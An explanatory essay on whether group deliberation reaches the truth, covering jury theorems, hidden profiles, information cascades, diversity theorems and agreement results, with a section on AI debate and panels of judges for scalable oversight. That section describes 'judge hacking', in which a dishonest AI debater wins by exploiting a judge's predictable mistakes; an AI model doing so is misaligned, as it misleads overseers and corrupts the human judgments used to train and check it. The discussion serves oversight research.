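# Does group deliberation reach the truth, and when does it fail?

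## What it means for a group to reach the truth

Group deliberation is the exchange of evidence and arguments among people before they make a decision. Juries, legislatures, company boards, panels of judges and teams of intelligence analysts all deliberate. People value deliberation partly because members may accept a decision more readily once they have had their say, but mainly because discussing a question should help a group answer it more accurately. Social psychologists, lawyers and political theorists have long asked whether it does, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now have their own reasons to ask.

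In *Group Judgments* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed the research, limiting himself to questions with demonstrably correct answers. He reasoned that a method that often fails on simple matters of fact is likely to fail on disputed matters of value too. He found that discussion fairly dependably brings members' opinions closer together and makes them more confident in the view they share. Both effects occur in groups that are wrong as well as in groups that are right, so a jury's unity and confidence don't show that its verdict is sound.

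### Voting, talking and judging

The alternative to deliberation is aggregation, which means combining separate judgments by a rule, such as averaging or majority vote, without discussion. Its best-known success comes from a fair in England, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. As Sunstein retells the story, the average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox's actual weight, because high guesses offset low ones. But averaging cannot help much if everyone errs in the same direction, or if nobody knows anything useful. The fuel that powers a space shuttle weighs four million pounds. When members of the University of Chicago's law faculty guessed its weight, their median answer was 200,000 pounds, and one enormous guess raised their mean to almost 56 million.

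Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, call the benefit of averaging and voting "error-damping" and the benefit of discussion "information-pooling". Error-damping works best when people form their judgments independently, whereas information-pooling requires them to influence one another. Discussion gives each member more facts to reason from, and other members may catch errors in their reasoning. In intermediate methods, members see one another's estimates and revise their own without giving reasons.

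A group of equals also differs from a judge who hears advocates. Each juror may hold a piece of the evidence and may speak, and each one votes. In a trial before a judge, the advocates know the case and argue fixed sides, while the judge knows little beyond what they present and alone decides. A juror who discovers that she was wrong can help the group by saying so, whereas an advocate who says so loses the case. We therefore trust a jury because its members have an interest in telling what they know, and a trial before a judge because each side has an interest in exposing the other's mistakes. A panel of judges combines the two arrangements, since its members hear the same advocates and then vote or talk among themselves.

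### Four yardsticks

Whether a group counts as accurate depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that five colleagues answer twenty yes-or-no questions alone and get 15, 12, 12, 11 and 10 right. The average member gets 12 right and the best member 15. A majority vote on their separate answers, taken before any discussion, gets 14 right. Someone with all the evidence the five hold between them would get 18. The five then discuss each question and give joint answers, of which 13 are right. The group has done better than its average member, but worse than its best member, the majority vote or someone with all the evidence.

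The group did better than its average member but worse than its best member, and worse than it would have done with a one-minute vote. It also missed at least five questions that its evidence could have settled. Someone summarizing only the comparison with the average member could still truthfully report that groups outperform individuals.

Each yardstick suits a different purpose. The average member's accuracy shows how well an outsider would do, on average, by consulting one member at random. The best member is a harder standard, and a slightly unfair one, because often nobody knows who the best member is until the answers have been checked. Comparing the group's answer with a vote taken before discussion shows what the discussion added. Sunstein argues that if votes and averages are already accurate, a deliberating group may owe its accuracy to its size rather than to its discussion. The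 last yardstick is the pooled-information answer, the one that all the members' evidence together supports. It measures how much of the group's information went unused, but researchers can usually apply it only in experiments where they handed out the evidence themselves. This answer can also be false, because evidence can mislead, so a jury that pools everything and reasons without fault may still convict an innocent person.

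Sunstein describes three ways discussion could help a group do better than its average member. If one member has the right answer, the others may come to accept it, and the group then does as well as its best member. Members may also combine facts that none of them held in full, or come up with an idea that none of them had before the discussion, and in either case the group can do better than its best member. In the studies he reviewed, groups answering questions with definite answers mostly did about as well as their average member or slightly better, but worse than their best member.

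A group can most easily defer to the right person when the answer is demonstrable, meaning that whoever has it can show the others, in terms they accept, that it is correct. Hastie and colleagues give the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents. A member who has worked out that it costs five can prove it in one line of arithmetic, but there is no such proof for a sound hunch about next month's oil price.

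### A hidden profile

Voting fails completely on some problems. Suppose three people must choose between options A and B, and the better option is the one with more merits. B has three merits, and all three people know them. A has six, but each person knows only two, and no two people know the same ones. Each person therefore knows more merits of B than of A and votes for B, although A is better.

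| | Merits of B known | Merits of A known | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | B1, B2, B3 | A1, A2 | B, by 3 to 2 |
| Member 2 | B1, B2, B3 | A3, A4 | B, by 3 to 2 |
| Member 3 | B1, B2, B3 | A5, A6 | B, by 3 to 2 |
| All three together | B1, B2, B3 | A1 to A6 | A, by 6 to 3 |

The members vote unanimously for B. Adding up their private tallies also favours B, by nine points to six, because the sum counts each of B's three merits three times. The members can find out that A is better only by telling one another what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a problem in which each member's own evidence favours a wrong option while the combined evidence favours the right one. Hastie and colleagues conclude that no scheme of averaging or voting can reliably solve such problems.

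If each member mentioned just one merit of A, everyone would know four merits of A and three of B, and all three members would switch to A. But nobody has an obvious reason to mention one, because the members agree from the start, and when they explain why they like B, they repeat what the others already know. Experiments that split up evidence in this way have become a standard test of group discussion.

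On this question, a group that settles on B does as well as its average member, its best member and its vote before discussion, all of which were wrong. Only a comparison with the answer that its members' combined information supports would show that the discussion failed. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know when a question has this structure. Hastie and colleagues chose questions on which they expected teammates to know different things, but still could not establish which types of question benefit from discussion.

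### How groups fail

Much of the research concerns three ways discussion goes wrong: people copy each other, they don't share evidence they have, and like-minded groups grow more extreme.

Copying other people's choices can be sensible. A committee member whose own evidence points to A hears two colleagues choose B, assumes they know something she doesn't, and chooses B too. The next speaker has heard three people choose B and has even more reason to follow, although the third choice added no information. This is an information cascade, a sequence of decisions in which people sensibly follow earlier choices and stop revealing what they know. A long run of agreement may then rest on the evidence of the first two speakers.

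Evidence can stay unspoken even when no one copies anyone else. Members of the A/B group had nothing to disagree about, so the useful facts never came up. Sunstein adds that fear of disapproval can silence a member who is quite sure of her facts. He also argues that members have too little incentive to speak up, because whoever does so bears the whole burden while everyone shares the benefit of a better decision. He cites the US Senate committee that in 2004 examined the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. In his reading, its central complaint was that the CIA had failed to draw out and combine information that its own employees had.

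In group polarisation, a group moves after discussion to a more extreme version of the view it already leaned towards. Sunstein gives the example of American federal appeal judges, whose votes are especially ideological when they sit only with colleagues appointed by presidents of the same party. Polarisation may bring a group closer to the truth if it already leaned the right way, but discussion pushes a group just as hard when it leaned the wrong way.

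### Kinds of diversity

The usual remedy for these problems is a more diverse group, but "diverse" can mean at least three things. Members may hold different evidence, use different methods, or start from different opinions.

The members of the A/B group all hold the same opinion, even though their evidence about A is as diverse as it could be. A poll of the group would suggest that they had nothing to teach one another. People can also disagree when they have the same evidence, as two economists with the same table of figures can for years. Discussion between them adds no new data, but it does give each a motive to look for flaws in the other's argument.

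Diversity of method means that people use different ways to get from evidence to an answer. One student in the study by Hastie and colleagues estimated the number of Starbucks shops in the United States by starting with the four in a single Chicago neighbourhood and scaling up city by city. The student's estimate was 3,000, and the true figure was 10,924. A teammate who had the same facts but scaled up by population would probably have been wrong too, but by a different amount, and averaging estimates works better when their errors differ.

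Visible variety does not guarantee any of the three. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports tests of juries made up of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots. Juries that mixed models from different families were still less accurate than they would have been if the jurors' errors had been unrelated. This may be partly because all the jurors worked from the same instructions.

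### AI debate, and why researchers want panels

AI debate applies the courtroom arrangement to AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a procedure in which two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, and each system tries only to win. Many later experiments assign the debaters opposing answers, one right and one wrong, and some use a weaker AI model as the judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge questions it. Consultancy represents ordinary practice, where a person rates one system's work and nobody contradicts it. Debate was proposed because developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their output, and people may soon have to judge work that they cannot check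 alone. Researchers call this general problem scalable oversight. A judge who would never find the flaw in a long computer program may still recognise it once an equally skilled opponent points it out.

In such a debate, the judge follows a single line of objection and reply, and nobody tries to pool all the evidence. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater suggests Alaska for a holiday and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the A/B problem is debated with room for three statements a side, and both debaters simply list merits, the judge hears three for each option and cannot tell which has more. A's debater does better to claim that A has more merits than B and to challenge the opponent to name a fourth for B.

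When a debate has one judge, there is no average or best member to compare the judge with. The natural comparisons are with the judge's own answers without the debate and after a consultancy. When several judges rule on the same question, the comparisons used for groups apply again.

Interest in such panels comes from doubts about the single human judge. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), point out that human judgments enter at every stage of training AI systems to behave as people want, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. One of the five weaknesses they list is that people can verify only what their expertise allows. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human at the end of the chain as "fast becoming the weak link" and says that errors made under time pressure pass into the system through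 training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) goes further, arguing that on the hardest tasks a person's approval does not indicate that the work is correct, and that debate may not help because it offers no good way to combine overlapping evidence. The A/B group's tallies, which counted B's merits three times, are a small example of this problem.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has turned these doubts into research questions. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda starts from a model that knows more than its human raters and produces work whose quality is knowable in principle, even if it isn't immediately apparent. AISI asks whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident ratings, or less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It also asks whether pooling several raters' responses would help, whether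 raters should discuss their preferences before they rate, and whether people could tell which of two copies of a strong model is right when one points out flaws in the other's argument. The older research on groups bears on all of these questions, since the first two concern aggregation, the third deliberation and the last AI debate.

Panels of judges might also make it harder for a debater to win dishonestly. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue on theoretical grounds that a debater can win by exploiting a judge's predictable mistakes instead of by being right, which is known as judge hacking, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. A dishonest debater can win over a single judge by exploiting one mistake, but to win a majority vote of three it has to mislead at least two judges, which is hardly more difficult if all three make the same mistakes. In *Humans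 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) take up this argument and note that existing debate experiments had relied on one judge at a time. They therefore gave the AI judges on a panel opposing beliefs about the topic before the debate, and compared panels of a single model with panels of several. They also gave the judges on the mixed panels different invented personal backgrounds, so the comparison cannot show which kind of diversity caused any difference.

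## Theory: majority votes when judges share their errors

The oldest argument for trusting a group doesn't involve discussion. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered people voting between two answers, one of them right. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p, above one half, of choosing the right answer, and that the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

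The proof needs only the binomial formula. With n voters (n odd, to avoid ties), the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The majority is right when k is at least (n+1)/2, so its accuracy is

M(n) = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k), summed from k = (n+1)/2 to k = n.

For three voters with p = 0.6 this comes to 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 0.65.

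| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The bottom row shows the theorem in reverse. If each voter is wrong more often than right, a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong. The effect of adding two voters to a group explains why one half is the turning point. The new voters can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both of them vote against its majority. They correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one if p is above one half, and less often if p is below it.

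When each voter is only slightly more reliable than a coin flip, it takes a large group to make the majority reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, majority accuracy passes 80% with 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, but this takes 71 voters if each is right 55% of the time and 1,771 if each is right 51% of the time. When competence is unequal, the majority can also be less accurate than the best voter. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, which is better than the panel's average member (70%) but worse than its best.

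### Counting judges who err together

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann point out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because they heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same overheated room. A witness who lies convincingly can mislead many jurors at once, so if one juror is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

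The cost of such overlap can be worked out. Score each judge 1 for a right vote and 0 for a wrong one. Each score has variance p(1−p). Let r be the error correlation between any two judges, so that each pair of scores has covariance r·p(1−p). The variance of the total score is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of judges who are right:

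Variance of the vote share = [p(1−p)/n] × [1 + (n−1)r].

If the judges were independent, the second bracket would be 1. A panel of m independent judges would have variance p(1−p)/m, and setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / [1 + (n−1)r].

Seven judges with an error correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.5 independent judges. With a correlation of 0.7, they are equivalent to about 1.3. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 when r is 0.3. The same arithmetic applies to juries of LLMs, whose errors overlap even when the models come from different families.

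The effective number measures how much the vote share varies and does not directly give the majority's accuracy. Two hypothetical panels of three judges each answer a hundred questions.

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 42 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 42 |
| Panel B | 24 | 54 | 0 | 22 | 78 |

If each judge on a panel is the lone dissenter equally often, then every judge on both panels is right on 60 questions, and any two judges on the same panel are both right on 42. The error correlation is therefore 0.25 on both panels, and the effective number of judges is two. Yet the majority is right 42% of the time on panel A and 78% on panel B, compared with 65% for three independent judges. The panels differ because the lone dissenter is always right on panel A and always wrong on panel B, where the other mistakes fall on questions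 that all three judges miss. Measuring a panel's accuracy therefore requires comparing its majority verdicts with the right answers.

### When everyone sees the same evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) explains why Condorcet's conclusion looks too optimistic for real courtrooms, where the law forbids jurors to use any evidence but what they hear in court. In its example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, and nobody can think of how it got there unless the person was present. A thousand jurors would be no more reliable than twelve in this case, because the same evidence would mislead them all.

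In Condorcet's model, each vote is a separate signal of whether the defendant is guilty. Dietrich and List add an intermediate step, in which guilt or innocence produces a body of evidence and all the jurors vote on that evidence. The jurors differ only in how they read it. One may take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, another may take it as a sign of guilt, and a third may miss it. The ideal reading is the verdict a perfect interpreter would reach from the evidence without knowing the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of reaching the ideal reading, and once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' readings are independent. Condorcet's reasoning then applies to the ideal reading instead of the truth. As the jury grows, its majority becomes ever more certain to match the ideal reading, even when misleading evidence makes that reading wrong.

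Suppose the evidence misleads in one case in ten, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror finds the ideal reading of it 60% of the time. If M(n) is the probability that a majority of n jurors finds that reading, the majority's accuracy is 0.9M(n) + 0.1[1 − M(n)], because when the evidence misleads, the jury is right only if it misreads it. A single juror is right 58% of the time, 11 jurors 70% and 101 jurors 88%, and accuracy never exceeds 90% however many jurors there are. The correlation between jurors' errors is only about 0.015, so someone checking the records of two jurors would probably conclude that they were independent, and would wrongly expect a very large jury to be right almost every time.

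Besides capping the probability that the verdict is correct, shared evidence can stop a jury from convicting at all. In the published version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2004) show that under a strict enough standard of reasonable doubt, even a jury of unlimited size may be unable to establish a defendant's guilt.

Dietrich and Spiekermann trace the problem to a conflict between Condorcet's two main assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Votes become independent only if we hold fixed everything that affects several voters at once, including the evidence, the witnesses and the heat in the room. But once we hold all that fixed, most people will get some cases wrong, which violates the second assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore no longer require voters to be more likely right than wrong in every case. They require only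 that a voter's accuracy exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Majorities still become more reliable as the group grows, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

This limit can be low. In one of the encyclopedia's illustrative distributions, voters are better than a coin in 62% of cases, equally good in 15%, and worse in 23%. A single voter is right about 61% of the time, and an unlimited crowd only 69.5%. In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as their encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the infallible crowd to unjustified premises and defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

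A group can exceed the cap on its accuracy if each new member brings new evidence. Ten doctors who each run their own test on a patient know more than ten doctors who read the same scan. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that something about the patient's physiology could still spoil all the tests at once.

Discussion can make a majority vote more or less accurate. It usually makes each member better informed, but it also gives members more sources in common, which makes their votes more alike. Suppose seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, so that their majority is right 71% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, their shared opinion must be right more than 71% of the time to improve on the vote before discussion. If such a discussion raised every member's accuracy from 60% to 68%, it would lower the panel's accuracy from 71% to 68%.

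### What diversity does for an average

When people estimate a quantity instead of choosing between two answers, an exact identity shows what their differences contribute. Let θ be the true value, s the estimate of one member and c the average of all the estimates. Each member's error splits into two parts:

s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes, because the deviations from an average sum to zero, and what remains can be rearranged as

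(c − θ)² = average of (s − θ)² − average of (s − c)².

The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the average guess. Lu Hong and Scott Page call this the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose the true value is 50 and three people guess 48, 54 and 66. Their squared errors are 4, 16 and 256, which average 92. The average guess is 56, and the squared distances from it are 64, 4 and 100, so the spread is also 56. The theorem gives a squared error of 92 − 56 = 36, which matches the average guess being off by 6.

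Because the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average squared error. The average guess can still be further off than the best member's guess, as it is here, where the best guess was off by 2.

Increasing the spread of a group's guesses doesn't necessarily make the group more accurate. Romaniega (2023) explains in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that the spread and the average squared error depend on the same guesses, so changing one generally changes the other. If the third person above had guessed 78 instead of 66, the spread would have tripled, from 56 to 168, but the average squared error would have risen from 92 to 268, and the squared error of the average from 36 to 100. More varied guesses help if their errors offset the existing ones, but a wild guess on the side where the group already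 errs makes the group more diverse and less accurate.

### Does diversity trump ability?

In 2004 Hong and Page made a bolder claim, that a random group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best ones. In their model, a problem has finitely many possible solutions, exactly one of them best. Given any proposed solution, a solver either keeps it or replaces it with another that is at least as good, and applying the same solver again to the result changes nothing. Hong and Page assume that no solver always reaches the best solution, that for every other solution some solver can change it, and that one solver is better on average than all the rest. Members of a group take turns until none of them can change the result. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ solvers drawn at random outperform the N₁ individually best solvers out of N drawn from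 the same pool. The draws may include many copies of the same solver.

Romaniega gives a small example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Of the three solvers, here called Ann, Ben and Cat, Ann can turn a into b and c into d, Ben can turn b into c, and Cat can turn a into b. Averaged over the four starting points, Ann scores 0.75 and the other two score 0.69 each. Starting from a, Ann gets stuck at b, as would a second Ann, but Ben can turn b into c, which Ann can then turn into d.

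The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated. If two solutions are equally good, one solver may change the first into the second and another may change it back, so the group never settles on an answer. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson argued that the repaired version is trivial. She illustrated the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by fifty rolls almost certainly includes all six. If the die is rolled ten thousand times and only the fifty best solvers are kept, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top solver. The "diverse" group wins because it contains the top solver and everyone else as well. The copies add nothing because Hong and Page's solvers, unlike fifty equally gifted people, cannot divide the work among themselves.

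Page had told employers to apply the theorem when choosing two hundred people from thousands of applicants. That advice requires comparing the top two hundred with a random two hundred, who are all different people, and the theorem does not cover that comparison.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten random solvers did better than the ten best from a pool of 6,840. Thompson reproduced the result but disputed the explanation. If diversity had caused the random group's advantage, groups built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure should have done better still, but in her runs they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

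Kuehn (2017) defends the theorem in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calling Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity. He says she fails to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics, though he finds her point about randomness valuable. Romaniega also cites a 2019 rejoinder by Singer, and notes that the replies to Thompson have dealt mainly with the simulation. Page had argued before the dispute, in an article for managers called *Making the Difference*, that different problem-solving tools can achieve more in combination than separately. The political theorist Hélène Landemore built an argument for democracy on the theorem, and continued to use the theorem after Thompson's article. In passages that Romaniega quotes, she argues that because nobody can predict which problems a country will face, it should include everyone's ways of thinking. She also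 argues that her model can serve as an ideal even if existing democracies fall short of it.

Kuehn's defence does not save the original theorem, because Thompson's counterexample has only four solutions and anyone can check it. But the theorem needs only a one-line fix, and a theorem with an easy proof can still describe something real. Landemore's point about unpredictable problems is a fair reason to include many kinds of people, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. Calling the model an ideal also does not make its assumptions more likely to hold in a parliament.

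Page's point about combining tools still holds, and Romaniega's own example supports it. Ben and Cat, working together, raise both a and b to c, which gives them an average of 0.81, compared with Ann's 0.75. This contradicts Romaniega's claim that a group without Ann cannot outperform her. Two weaker solvers can beat the best one if they get stuck in different places.

Group members also have to recognise an improvement when they see one. Hong and Page ensure this by assuming that everyone values the solutions in the same way and that nobody ever makes one worse, which in effect makes every step towards the answer demonstrable. Romaniega shows how much their result depends on these assumptions with a rival theorem, which he does not claim describes society. He lets one member of a highly diverse group make one solution worse, and has the group stop when one member reverses another's change.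 The diverse group then does worse than a more uniform group whose members never make a solution worse.

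## Theory: what honest discussion does to beliefs

The jury theorems are about counting the opinions people already hold, but discussion changes those opinions before the count. To find out the most discussion can achieve, theorists began with ideal speakers, who want the truth, report honestly and draw every correct inference from what they hear.

### Agreeing to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities of an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. This holds even if the two have quite different evidence. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

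The proof starts with the set of all states of the world that their common knowledge leaves open. Alice's evidence divides this set into groups, and she cannot tell apart the states within a group. She must give the event the same probability, q₁, in every group, because otherwise her probability would not be common knowledge. The event's probability over the whole set is an average of these identical numbers, so it is also q₁. The same argument for Bob shows that this probability is q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

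Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann's example can be pictured as a draw from four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. Alice learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), Bob learns only whether it is the 4, and both want to know whether it is a 1 or a 4. If the card is the 1, Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's figure. But Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his figure, because he cannot rule out the 3, and if the card were the 3, she would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1.

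If they now announce their figures in turn, they end up agreeing. Alice says 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would say 1/2 whatever the card. Bob says 1/3, which rules out the 4. Alice says 1/2 again. If the card were the 3, she would now have said 0, so Bob concludes that the card is low and moves to 1/2. This is the answer they would reach by pooling their information.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that such an exchange always ends in agreement if each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms. Agreement may take a long time, though. For any number n, there is a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at the nth. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that a number of messages of order 1/(δε²) is enough to bring two people's probabilities within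 ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much the two people know. For a gap of 0.1 and a probability of 90%, that is on the order of a thousand short messages.

People do not argue like this. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both were ideal reasoners with the same priors, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He thought this might count against the assumption of common priors, but people may also suspect one another of bias. But stubborn disagreement doesn't prove that anyone was irrational. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) argued that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context.

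### Agreement that misses the answer

Aumann's theorem guarantees agreement but not accuracy. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, give a simple example. Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that their results differ. Alice sees heads, and Bob's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she says 50%. She would have said the same if she had seen tails, so Bob learns nothing from her estimate and also says 50%. They agree immediately, and repeating their estimates would not change them, although either would know the answer if the other revealed their result.

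In this case, the average member, the best member and a vote before discussion all do no better than a coin toss, and neither does the group after any number of rounds of discussion. If the members pooled all their information, they would be certain to get the right answer.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare, and in a mathematical sense they are. If the coins are even slightly biased, the exchange works. Suppose Bob's coin lands heads 52% of the time. Alice then says the probability that the results differ is 48% if she sees heads and 52% if she sees tails, so her announcement reveals how her coin landed. But this helps only if people state their probabilities exactly and listeners know how to interpret them. If Alice rounds to the nearest ten per cent, she says 50% either way, and Bob again can't tell what she saw.

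Kong and Schoenebeck also identify a large class of cases in which agreement does pool the evidence. They measure the value of a piece of evidence X by its mutual information with the outcome W, written I(X;W), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about W that comes from learning X. If the two people's evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed, as with two witnesses whose mistakes are unrelated, then

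I(X₁,X₂;W) ≤ I(X₁;W) + I(X₂;W).

Suppose the pieces of evidence people hold are together worth no more than the sum of their separate values. When people nearly agree, whatever each of them still holds back is worth at most some small ε on its own, so with n people the unshared evidence is worth at most nε in total. The two coins violate this condition, because each is worth nothing alone but together they are worth one bit, the whole answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) similarly shows that, under a related condition, any procedure that brings two people to agreement also makes them accurate. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) analyses two people who tell each other which action they think best until they agree, and finds that the value of this procedure falls exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

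A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Aumann imagines two people who know nothing about a coin's bias and toss it separately. One head justifies a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and so do three heads and a tail. Suppose Alice announces 2/3 and Bob announces 1/3. If each made one toss, their pooled evidence supports 1/2. If Alice made four tosses and Bob made one, it supports 4/7, and if Bob made four and Alice made one, it supports 3/7. Ideal reasoners could work out which is right through further rounds of announcements, but it is much easier to say how many heads they saw. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes how a human who tried the ideal method would get stuck: "So your credence is now 70%, which implies ... umm ... I got nothing". A group that wants the pooled-information answer should therefore exchange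 its evidence as well as its conclusions.

### A cascade, step by step

People often reveal even less than a probability. Each person chooses only once, and the others see only which option they chose. Sensible people in this position can all end up choosing the wrong option, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) and Banerjee showed in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992).

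Suppose people choose in turn between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each person has a private signal that points to the right option two times in three. They see all earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Everyone knows these rules.

The first person follows her signal. The second follows his if it matches her choice. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

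Suppose the first two people both chose A. For the third person, the first choice makes the odds on A 2 to 1. The second choice is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. The second person would choose A with probability 5/6 if A is right and 2/3 if B is right, so his choice multiplies the odds by 5/4, raising them to 5 to 2. If the third person's own signal points to B, the odds halve to 5 to 4, and she still chooses A. Because she would choose A whatever her signal, her choice adds no information. The fourth person therefore faces the same odds of 5 to 2, and a cascade has begun.

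If the first two people chose differently, the second must have had a contrary signal. The two signals cancel out, so the third person is in the same position as the first.

The first two both choose the right option with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9, and both choose the wrong one with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. They split with the remaining probability of 2/9. Since a split restarts the process, the share of cascades that settle on the wrong option is 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 2/7, which is about 29%. Some cascade is almost inevitable, because the chance of five split pairs in a row is about 1 in 1,800.

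Someone far down the queue is therefore right 71% of the time, barely more often than a person who uses only her own signal (67%). If 101 people instead voted on their own signals without seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. Because all the signals are equally reliable, the majority's answer is the one the group would reach by pooling every signal.

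The 29% error rate depends on what people do when their evidence is balanced. If they follow their own signal, the first two choices reveal both signals, and 20% of cascades end wrong. If they copy the person before them, everyone ends up copying the first person, and 33% of cascades end wrong.

Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch emphasised. Suppose someone publishes one extra signal, of the same quality as the others, that points to B. The odds on A fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next person whose own signal points to B chooses B. Even if a thousand people have already chosen A, their choices rest on so little evidence that one more public signal can end the cascade. Stating probabilities would also prevent the cascade. The third person would say 83% if her signal pointed to A and 56% if it pointed to B, so everyone after her could tell which signal she had.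 The experiments on social influence test whether people copy as the model predicts.

### Repeated averaging

Members of a cascade at least reason correctly about what they see. In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot studied a much simpler habit, in which people keep moving their estimates towards those of the people they listen to. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1, then person i's next estimate is

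xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

If everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, and every person's opinion can reach every other person, directly or through intermediaries, the estimates converge to a consensus, which is a weighted average of the opening estimates, Σ sᵢ xᵢ(0). The weight sᵢ is person i's influence, which depends on who listens to i and how influential those listeners are.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when a large group reaches the truth if its members repeatedly average one another's estimates. When the initial estimates are independent and right on average, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero.

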